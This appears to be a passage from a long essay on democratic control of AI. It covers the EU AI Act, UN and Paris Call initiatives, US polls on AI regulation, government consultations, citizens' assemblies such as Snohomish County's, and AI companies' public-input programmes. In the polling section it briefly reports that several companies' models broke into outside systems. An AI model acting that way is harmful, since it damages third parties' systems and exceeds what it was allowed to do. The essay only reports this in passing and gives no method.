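Defenders of the Act can point out that MEPs, who are directly elected, voted for it by more than ten to one. Parliament also changed the experts' draft. It secured a rule, which campaigners had wanted, requiring public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. Legislators delegated the details because they couldn't write them all, and they can take that work back.

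Courts add another check. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Ordinary people find it much harder to bring a case there directly, because they have to show that a decision affects them individually. But they can sue in their own country, where judges can refer questions of EU law to the EU's highest court. In 2014, in a case that an Irish campaign group had helped to start, that court struck down a 2006 law, passed by Parliament and the Council, that made telecoms companies store everyone's call records.

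This is a good answer to the claim that Europeans have no control over the Act, but a weaker one to Manuputty, whose country had an elected parliament and independent courts throughout the scandal. They did eventually work. MPs and journalists exposed what had happened, and the government resigned in January 2021, although the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. If a badly written technical standard caused similar harm, voters wouldn't know whom to blame, and the committee members who wrote it would have no office to resign from.

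The people whose situation today is most like Manuputty's must also wait longer for the Act's rules to apply. The Act treats systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk, so legislators' postponement of high-risk rules until December 2027 covers them.

### The United Nations and the Paris Call

The AI Act gives Europeans some power over American companies, whose home government they can't vote out. It gives no such power to people in Kenya or Indonesia, and international bodies are trying to provide it.

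In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN secretary-general nominates its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks but may not tell governments what to do. It resembles the EU's scientific panel, but the UN has no equivalent of the Commission that can demand documents or impose fines.

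On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

Smaller groups have moved faster. Uuk mentions that Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries and the EU, proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) explains that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings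 about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories can decide when testing is appropriate, and nobody else can hold them to their promises.

### Accountability without a world electorate

If one of these plans produced a body that could order a developer to withdraw a model, voters could not remove its leaders, because there is no world election. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted in a 1999 essay that international organisations could ever be democratic. He argued that citizens struggle to control foreign policy even in their own countries, and that the larger the group, the less any one person's view counts.

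International bodies usually answer to the public indirectly, through national governments. Voters elect a government, it sends a representative to the international body, and the representative helps to choose and supervise the officials. This chain is long and gives people unequal influence. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and many governments never faced a free election. National parliaments could strengthen accountability by insisting that their countries' representatives publish their votes and answer questions about them.

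In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane argue that powerful bodies can be accountable without a global democracy. Governments can supervise them, funders can withhold money, courts can review their decisions and other organisations can damage their reputations. Grant and Keohane also distinguish the people who give a body its power from the people its decisions affect. For example, the World Bank answers mainly to the governments that fund it, but its projects may flood a village whose residents had no part in choosing the Bank's directors.

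The Bank partly addressed this problem in 1993 by setting up an Inspection Panel. People who believe that a Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. In 1995 the Bank withdrew from a large dam in Nepal after the panel's first case. The panel can't stop a project by itself, because it reports to the Bank's board, but it has to hear villagers' complaints.

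An international AI body could have an independent panel to hear complaints. A hospital in Nairobi that lost patients' records to an AI-assisted attack, for example, could ask the panel whether the body's testers had followed their own rules, and the body would have to reply in public. A citizens' assembly with members from around the world could advise on those rules. Neither would help much against a catastrophe that left no time for complaints, so governments would still have to supervise the body in advance.

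None of this would work on companies whose governments didn't take part. The United States and China didn't sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. Both companies still have to answer the European Commission's questions if they want to offer their models in Europe.

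## What the public wants from AI policy and whether governments listen

Elected politicians are the main link between voters and the bodies that regulate AI, so it matters whether they know what voters want and act on it. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast and that the government should regulate it more. Pollsters learned much less about which rules people want or who they think should write them.

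### Five polls on the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | Right or current pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | 14% |
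| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 21% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 27% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving "too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace"? | 59% | 33% |
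| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 37% |

Question wording probably explains most of the 22-point gap between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, which were taken within two weeks of each other. Quinnipiac's phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" gives people a reason to want a slowdown and implies that it would end, while CBS's question gave no reason. Sampling error can't explain the gap. The margins of error were 3.5 and 2.5 points, so if both polls had asked the same question, chance would rarely have put their results more than about 4 points apart.

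The other three pollsters asked people to judge the pace of AI, not to say what companies should do about it. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown because China might not join in. Fox also asked its question in January, months before several companies' models broke into outside systems.

In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports a sixth poll with a lower figure than any of these, in which half of 1,502 registered voters thought AI was moving too fast. A new group launched by Alex Bores commissioned the poll. Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law, so he would have had reason to hope for a higher figure.

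Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four of Hendrix's polls that gave results by party. In three of the four, most Republicans also said that AI was moving too fast. In the fourth, the CBS poll, 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

### Support for regulation

Americans agree more about regulating AI than about how fast it should develop. In September, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed this, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 people for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) and found that 76 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68 per cent of Republicans.

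Americans agree less about who should regulate AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents picked the three bodies they most trusted to do it. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48 per cent, ahead of a new federal agency (33 per cent) and AI companies (21 per cent). Yet MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) describes a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74 per cent wanted a bipartisan government agency. An agency may appeal more when pollsters call it bipartisan, or when people don't have to choose it from a list.

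Supporters of expert-led regulation can fairly cite the Navigator result, but the pollsters didn't ask whether people who trust independent experts still want elected politicians to appoint those experts, set their goals and dismiss them if they fail.

We also learn little from these polls about what people would give up for safety. Quinnipiac did mention one tradeoff, slower development, but most of its respondents wanted AI to slow down anyway. In Navigator's survey, half of the respondents named health and science among the two things about AI that made them most hopeful. A harder question would be whether they would wait an extra year for a new treatment so that testers could examine the model behind it.

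### Opinion in other countries

AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) presents an online survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Natali Helberger, Sophie Morosoli and colleagues ran it in April 2025. In all six countries, people rejected the idea that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. When asked what regulation should protect, they put human rights first.

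Helberger and her colleagues contrast this with the European Commission's 2025 plan for AI, which mentions innovation 62 times and citizens six times, mainly as people who need training. The contrast somewhat overstates the gap between the public and the Commission. Someone who opposes unrestricted AI might still accept a delay to some of the EU's rules, and the same respondents wanted regulation only for high-risk systems. Many also had mixed feelings about how to regulate.

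The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute asked about trust in a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. According to *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025), people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, but only 21 per cent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. People may think that companies have a duty to control their products but doubt that they will.

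### Whether people know enough to have settled views

Defenders of expert rule can object that many people answer polls about subjects they have hardly considered. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this in 1964. He studied Americans whom researchers had interviewed several times over four years and found that, on some issues, many changed their answers as if at random.

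Many people admit to knowing little about AI. When the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) asked whether the people leading AI development represented their interests, 54 per cent said they didn't know enough to answer.

Random answers can't explain a result like Quinnipiac's on safety standards, however. If some respondents had no opinion and chose "support" or "oppose" by chance, about half of them would have chosen "oppose". Only 9 per cent of the sample did, so at most about 18 per cent were guessing, and at least 77 per cent really supported the standards. This calculation doesn't rule out the possibility that some supporters agree with whatever a pollster proposes, or would change their minds after hearing the other side.

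In the USC survey, 73 per cent of daily AI users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76 per cent of people who never used AI. This small gap suggests that support for regulation does not come mainly from unfamiliarity with AI. The evidence is limited, though, because using a chatbot every day teaches people little about how a model behaves in a test for cyberattacks.

Opinion has also been fairly stable. Support for more regulation in Navigator's polls rose from 60 to 66 per cent between December 2025 and October 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September 2026, although the hacking incidents came to light in between. These are totals, so many people could have changed their minds in opposite directions without affecting them much. Researchers would have to interview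 the same people again to find out.

The objection is strongest when applied to question wording. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep America ahead of countries like China, but "careful" is an easy word to agree with. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a Brookings review of 218 studies, also found that many people hold mixed or inconsistent views.

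Still, a majority favours caution in nearly every version of the question. Politicians can rely on that, but not on any exact figure for how many people want a slowdown, and still less on one for how many want a stop. The campaign group Public Citizen exaggerates in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) when it writes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". In the CBS poll, only 12 per cent wanted companies to stop.

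Pollsters can get better-informed answers by briefing people first. In its August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) explained how AI differs from older software before asking for opinions. Whoever writes such a briefing can influence the answers, so people with opposing views need to check it. Citizens' assemblies go further by giving people time to question experts.

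### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Politicians can safely ignore a large majority if its members vote on other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Some respondents may have used "likely" loosely, and others may have doubted that any politician could help.

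AI has become a higher priority since then. In Navigator's polls, the share of people who put it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 21 per cent in October 2026. Inflation and the cost of living stood at 61 per cent.

The November midterms gave mixed evidence on how much AI mattered to voters. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI was the main reason for just 1 per cent of votes. But exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both can be true, because an issue can matter to someone without deciding their vote. For instance, most Republicans in the exit polls opposed a data centre in their area, but most still voted Republican.

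Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known by the day after the election to have lost had records favouring rapid AI development. Republicans lost seats for many reasons, so this alone doesn't show that voters punished them over AI. Isolating the effect of AI would require comparing these 13 with Republicans in similar districts who had more cautious records.

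Voters who care about AI may also not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

The local ballot measures on data centres, in which opponents won 40 of 41 contests, avoided these problems. People could vote on a data centre without also choosing a party or a tax policy. They could also see what they were voting about, and many expected it to affect their neighbourhood. Voters get no such ballot on how a company tests its models, so general elections put much less pressure on politicians to regulate frontier AI than one might expect from the polls.

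### Three governments that asked for comments

Governments can also ask people directly. Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. They chose these countries partly because their governments published the comments they received.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights are widely available | Safe and responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
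| Open for comments | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 29 January–6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510, of which 447 were public | 73 |
| Who responded | 74% individuals, 9% companies | 36% individuals, 24% companies (public responses only) | 58% academics, 25% private sector |
| Official response | A report that didn't explain how comments had affected it | An interim response linking concerns to planned actions | A final roadmap with the draft's structure and content |

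Roughly one person in a million responded to the American consultation. Officials announced it in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and many respondents answered only a few.

Colombia's science ministry finished its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry published the final version six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments carefully and used relevant ones, but the roadmap doesn't identify any resulting changes.

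Australia made the most effort. It held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller roundtables. During the consultation, an inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The report may have encouraged people to respond. In January 2024 the government explained what it had heard and what it planned to do. Its most concrete step was to set up a temporary expert group, which some respondents had asked for.

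Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy because of the comments. Their evidence that the governments did not explain how they used the comments is stronger than their evidence that the comments had no influence, since officials may use a good argument without crediting it. The American report, for example, advised against restricting open models for the time being. Many anonymous commenters had supported open models, but the report does not show whether their comments affected this advice.

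As with *GM Nation?*, the people who volunteer may not represent everyone else, which is a worse problem than their small numbers. Officials should therefore judge comments by their arguments, not count them as votes. They could also publish the main suggestions with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. This would cost little and might give people more reason to respond next time. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average across its member countries, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

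### Why policy differs from opinion

In the United States, AI regulation falls well short of what the public wants. Large majorities want compulsory safety standards, but Congress hasn't passed any for frontier AI. The gap between opinion and policy is harder to measure on the pace of AI development. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and 44 per cent of people in the CBS poll also wanted AI companies to keep their current pace or speed up. Policy is closer to opinion in the states that have passed AI safety laws, though those laws don't require a model to pass an independent test.

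Democratic critics of technocracy might blame experts who are insulated from the public, but such experts explain little of the gap between what Americans want and what their government does. The politicians who declined to pass a law were elected, and no federal body of experts had the power to overrule them. Insulated experts could explain some of what happens in Europe's standards committees.

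Industry influence is a better explanation. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American policy with public opinion on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that business groups and rich people had much more influence than average citizens. Critics replied that rich and middle-income people agreed on most of those questions, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes politicians followed. The draft order for federal oversight of AI stalled after Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Their rivals had wanted it, though, so the industry as a whole didn't simply get its way.

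The low priority the public gives AI policy is probably also a large part of the explanation, and it makes industry influence easier, as Stigler's theory suggests. Voters beat some of the same companies on data centres, which are a local and visible issue.

What the next Congress does will help to distinguish between these explanations. According to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Democrats won control of it in November, though Trump can still veto the bills they pass. If AI keeps rising among voters' priorities and Congress doesn't even vote on compulsory standards, the issue's low priority will be a weaker excuse for inaction, and voters will have more reason to ask who lobbied against the standards.

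## Whether citizens' assemblies can give the public a real say over AI

Polls can show that most people want more caution about AI, but not what they would decide after studying it together for weeks. A citizens' assembly is meant to find that out by having a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. AI companies have also consulted the public using some of these features. Almost none of these assemblies and consultations has required anyone to do what the participants wanted.

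### The assembly in Snohomish County

In 2025 reporters revealed that city employees in Washington State had been using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the reports helped persuade politicians in Snohomish County, near Seattle, to back an assembly on how their government should use AI. The nonprofit Civic Genius ran the assembly over three weekends in spring 2026.

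1. Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses, as the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address (Greene Barrett).
2. From the people who replied, software drew a random group that matched the county's population. Civic Genius wanted 40 members, and 29 took part. They received $500 each and free childcare.
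3. Members questioned specialists in technology, law and government, and studied a list of AI tools that the county already used.
4. They argued in small groups and acted out scenes, including one in which an AI phone operator failed to grasp that a caller was reporting a heart attack. Then they drafted proposals and stuck comments on one another's drafts.
5. They voted anonymously, and a proposal needed 80 per cent support to pass.

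Thirty-five proposals passed. Members wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and they wanted humans to make all final decisions. They also asked for an oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees. The board would sort AI systems by risk and plan how to audit them.

A proposal that the county shouldn't use AI to replace a whole department or type of job got 79 per cent of the vote, but needed 80. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one too few. The 80 per cent rule stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also lets six people block a proposal, so it favours proposals that few members oppose.

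The county council had agreed in advance only to receive the recommendations, not to adopt them. In July it formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), and councillors have said they will consider turning the recommendations into law. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, which draws on nearly 300 assemblies, advises authorities to go further by promising publicly to respond to the recommendations or act on them, and then publishing regular progress reports.

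### Where organisers and experts can steer the result

Whoever writes the question has the most influence. Jessica Rhodes, a member who works in an elementary school, told KNKX that facilitators kept dismissing concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. The head of Civic Genius replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county controls. That is a fair reason, but it meant the organisers decided which of the members' concerns were relevant. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to append them to the report.

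Organisers also choose the witnesses. The Snohomish members heard from professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county staff. The county executive's office said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Staff might well have defended tools they had chosen, but their absence meant the members had to write rules for people they couldn't question. Inviting staff along with someone who had studied the tools critically would have dealt with both problems, much as Cambridge's review board heard scientists on both sides in 1976.

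Experts would have far more control under a plan in Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A council of 100 Americans would serve two-year terms and choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. They would first spend three months learning about AI from materials that experts in government and industry had compiled. They would select from existing drafts, some from the AI companies, and couldn't write their own. Members who thought companies shouldn't build a certain kind of model at all might find no draft that said so.

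A small assembly can also miss minority views by chance. If one person in 20 holds a particular view, a random group of 29 has about a 23 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. Organisers can reserve places based on characteristics such as age or neighbourhood, but only those they think of in advance.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs people might give to an assembly. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it should accept, but badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident. That work takes specialist knowledge, often has to happen within hours, and may involve details that would help an attacker.

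Emergencies need speed too, but officials who can do whatever they like in an emergency have too much power. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits beforehand. For example, it could let officials suspend a model for two weeks without a court's permission but require them to explain themselves afterwards. An assembly could later review whether officials stayed within the limits.

This is a sensible division, though values and technical facts are harder to separate in practice. One Snohomish group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others wanted a limit of 5 per cent. A 5 per cent error rate might be harmless in a tool that suggests wording for emails and terrible in one that identifies stolen cars for police. Members needed an expert to explain what counted as an error in each system before either number meant much.

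Ireland offers the best-known case of an assembly dealing with a question of values. In 2017, 99 citizens chosen to mirror the electorate recommended replacing the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined their work, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about two-thirds of voters voted to remove the ban. The assembly showed politicians that a change they had long avoided might be acceptable, but the decision belonged to the voters, who could have rejected it, as they did in 2024 with two other constitutional changes that had followed an assembly.

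### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, the former Taiwanese minister whom Weyl admired, want an assembly to take on the much larger question of how fast frontier AI should advance. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) begins with events in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for AI companies to ease the pace and Sam Altman agreed within hours. The race went on anyway because each company feared that the others wouldn't slow down. The American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other, and American companies and officials use the danger of losing to China as their main argument against binding rules.

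Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them all for days, but only if they all stay at their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose a company gains 3 if it and its only rival both slow down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 2 if it races, whatever its rival does. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, it can expect 3q from slowing down and 2 from racing. It should therefore slow down if q is more than two-thirds, so good evidence about what the rival is doing could change its decision.

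Now suppose racing against a rival who has slowed down is worth 4, because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then the better choice whatever q is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only something like a penalty would change the company's decision.

Landemore and Tang think the real situation is a stag hunt, because a temporary lead could end in a disaster that ruins the leader too. President Trump evidently disagrees. Hendrix quotes him telling reporters that month, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Who is right depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts' estimates differ enormously. Cooperation in a stag hunt also gets harder with more players. If five companies are each 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

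According to Landemore and Tang, the players need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Independent evaluators such as METR could verify this, but they depend too much on the companies to reassure a rival, let alone the Chinese government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and doesn't depend on the companies or any government.

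Such an assembly would be a better judge than the companies of how much risk is acceptable, because its members would share the risk and wouldn't be competing. But rivals might not believe it, because members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves and would be passing on what the evaluators told them. Somebody would also have to run the lottery in China, where people may not feel free to contradict their government.

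The only global assembly on this model took place in 2021, when about 100 people chosen by lot from around the world discussed the climate crisis and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, as De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues describe. They showed that such a meeting is possible, but they had no power over the governments they addressed. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) suggest using a similar body to counter the AI race.

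Landemore once went further, proposing with the philosopher John Tasioulas that a global citizens' assembly replace or join OpenAI's appointed board members (Democracy Without Borders). A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, so the assembly would have had real power, though only over one company.

### What AI companies did with the public's advice

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a scale for comparing exercises like these. Its "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, measure how much power an authority, such as a company or a regulator, has handed over.

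- Level 0: the authority decides alone.
- Level 1: it asks for advice when it wants to, on a question it has chosen, and interprets the answer as it likes.
- Level 2: participants produce a finished rule, which takes effect unless the authority rejects it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- Level 3: the participants' decision is binding, provided it is feasible.
- Level 4: a binding process starts automatically in certain circumstances, such as when the company plans to release a new model.
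- Level 5: the public process also controls when and how to hold such processes.

OpenAI began its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in 2023. The company chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, says the programme was purely advisory, had no connection to decisions about releasing models, and looked like "market research masquerading as a public good".

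Anthropic went a little further in 2023, when it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI model. Staff removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. That model gave less biased answers in some areas than the model trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles in training a model that it released.

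The participants had little preparation, and some of their suggestions were too vague to help engineers much. The Odyssean Institute quotes examples such as "AI should be more convenient" and blames the organisers for not explaining the task properly. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. A small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the general public.

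Meta's community forums were closer to a citizens' assembly because people discussed the questions with one another. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to talk about harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants.

Ovadya and colleagues graded Anthropic's and Meta's efforts. The table also applies their definitions to OpenAI's grants and the Snohomish assembly.

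| Exercise | Who took part | What happened to the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants | Ten teams and the people they consulted | OpenAI took it as advice | 1 at most |
| Anthropic's collective constitution | About 1,000 Americans | One clause helped to train a released model | Arguably 1 |
| Meta's forums on generative AI | More than 1,000 people each time | It informed Meta's policies and products | 1 |
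| Snohomish County assembly | 29 residents | The council received it | 1 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, advice on policy | Appointed specialists | Meta can reject it | 1 |
| Meta's Oversight Board, rulings on single posts | Appointed specialists | Meta has to follow it | 4 |

The only binding decisions in the table come from Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of lawyers, journalists and former politicians that wasn't designed to represent the public. Meta consulted everyone else without giving them the power to decide.

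The Level 1 exercises also differ in a way the scale does not measure. Snohomish residents can vote against councillors who ignore the assembly, but participants in Anthropic's exercise have no such power over the executives who left them out in 2026.

Landemore wants the companies to try again on a huge scale. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month, so the companies could use them to ask people around the world what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Online discussions, then national assemblies and finally a global assembly would improve the draft. Governments that ignored the result would damage their reputations, as they do when they violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

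This plan's main advantage is speed. Landemore acknowledges that the users of these products don't represent humanity and that AI models tend to flatten moral differences between cultures. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, explains how an AI summary could lose a minority's complaint. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, the model might fold them into a general point about "community impact", and with that many comments, the organisers might never notice. The risk would be greater in Landemore's plan, because the companies' own models would be summarising what people thought of the companies. An independent team could reduce that risk by comparing a random sample of the raw answers with the draft.

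### The case against adding more participation

Some political scientists object that assemblies leave out the organised groups that make democracy work. An assembly disbands after it reports, but parties, unions and campaign groups continue, so they can punish a politician who breaks a promise. They also have a reason to compromise, because they expect to deal with their opponents again.

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the United States chose an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families insisted on taking part. Agreeing on the algorithm took about a decade. Not everyone liked it, but most could accept it, partly because the groups had spent years learning what the others needed.

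Frontier AI develops too fast for anyone to spend ten years on each decision. Organised groups also leave people out. A facilitator at the Snohomish assembly, who used to collect residents' views for a nearby city, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners often dominate ordinary public meetings, while young working families seldom come. An assembly is better than an organised group at finding out what unorganised people think, but worse at making politicians listen. A union or a campaign group could adopt an assembly's recommendations and keep fighting for them after the assembly ends.

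In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that adding participation duplicates existing institutions, uses a lot of resources and can be morally short-sighted. He calls it "neither theoretically nor practically the right kind of response" to the injustices that worry its supporters. He would instead democratize the government departments and agencies that carry out policy.

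His argument is strong where a competent public body is already in charge. Snohomish County has an elected council, and some residents might have preferred better scrutiny of the county's software contracts to three weekends of discussion. The argument is weaker for frontier AI in the United States, where no federal agency has authority to approve or refuse a model, so there is little administration to improve.

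Ovadya and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that governments should simply regulate the companies. They agree that regulation is essential, but say that companies know more and can act faster, and that AI's effects cross borders. They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when the decision affects outsiders who can't opt out and is important enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is a safety threshold for releasing powerful models. But none of this gives a company much reason to let the public block a profitable release. A company that volunteers for Level 3 could presumably change its mind unless a law or contract bound it. Two of the paper's writers worked at Meta, which may help explain the group's optimism about companies.

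### Whether an assembly can produce trust without giving power

Theo Moriarty, a teacher who took part in the Snohomish assembly, hoped that events like it could help form "a baseline of trust". *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) presents such trust as a reason to consult the public. Rose, who worked on Meta's public engagement and is now at IBM, argues that consultation will bring AI closer to what society expects, "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". The public would choose values and priorities, and experts would put them into practice, leaving the experts free to solve technical problems "without constantly fighting political fires".

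Rose also wants the public to influence policy, so the plan is meant to do more than reassure people. But Rose treats wider use of AI as a benefit in itself, much as the European Commission did in 2020. An assembly that advised a government to use less AI would be doing its job, even though it would fail to increase adoption.

An assembly could become a way of producing trust. Imagine that the city with the benefit fraud programme invites 40 residents to advise on it, but asks them only how to word its letters to suspects. They agree on a kinder letter, and the city announces that ordinary people have shaped the programme. Residents might find this more convincing than a technical certificate, even though nobody has asked whether the programme should exist. The Snohomish assembly had a mild version of this problem. When one member saw how many AI tools the county already had, they asked why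 the assembly was there if the county was already using them.

Rose cites Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 while Tang and others were introducing new ways of consulting the public. But Taiwan also elected a new governing party in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid unusually well, so the figures can't show how much the consultations contributed.

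The French climate convention suggests that using a citizens' assembly to win public trust can fail. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter". They produced 149. He immediately rejected three, and his government and Parliament weakened many others. When the members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Newspapers reported this criticism from well-informed citizens whom the public had reason to believe.

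Researchers could test the effect directly by telling some people that a government had held an assembly and followed its advice, others that it had held one and ignored the advice, and a third group only that it had held one. If trust rose as much in the third group as in the first, officials could gain trust by holding an assembly without giving up any power over the decision.

### Legislatures, elected boards, unions and courts

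Other institutions already have powers that assemblies lack. Unions, for example, can stop work. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. But unions bargain for their own members, and no union represents the people whom a future AI system might harm.

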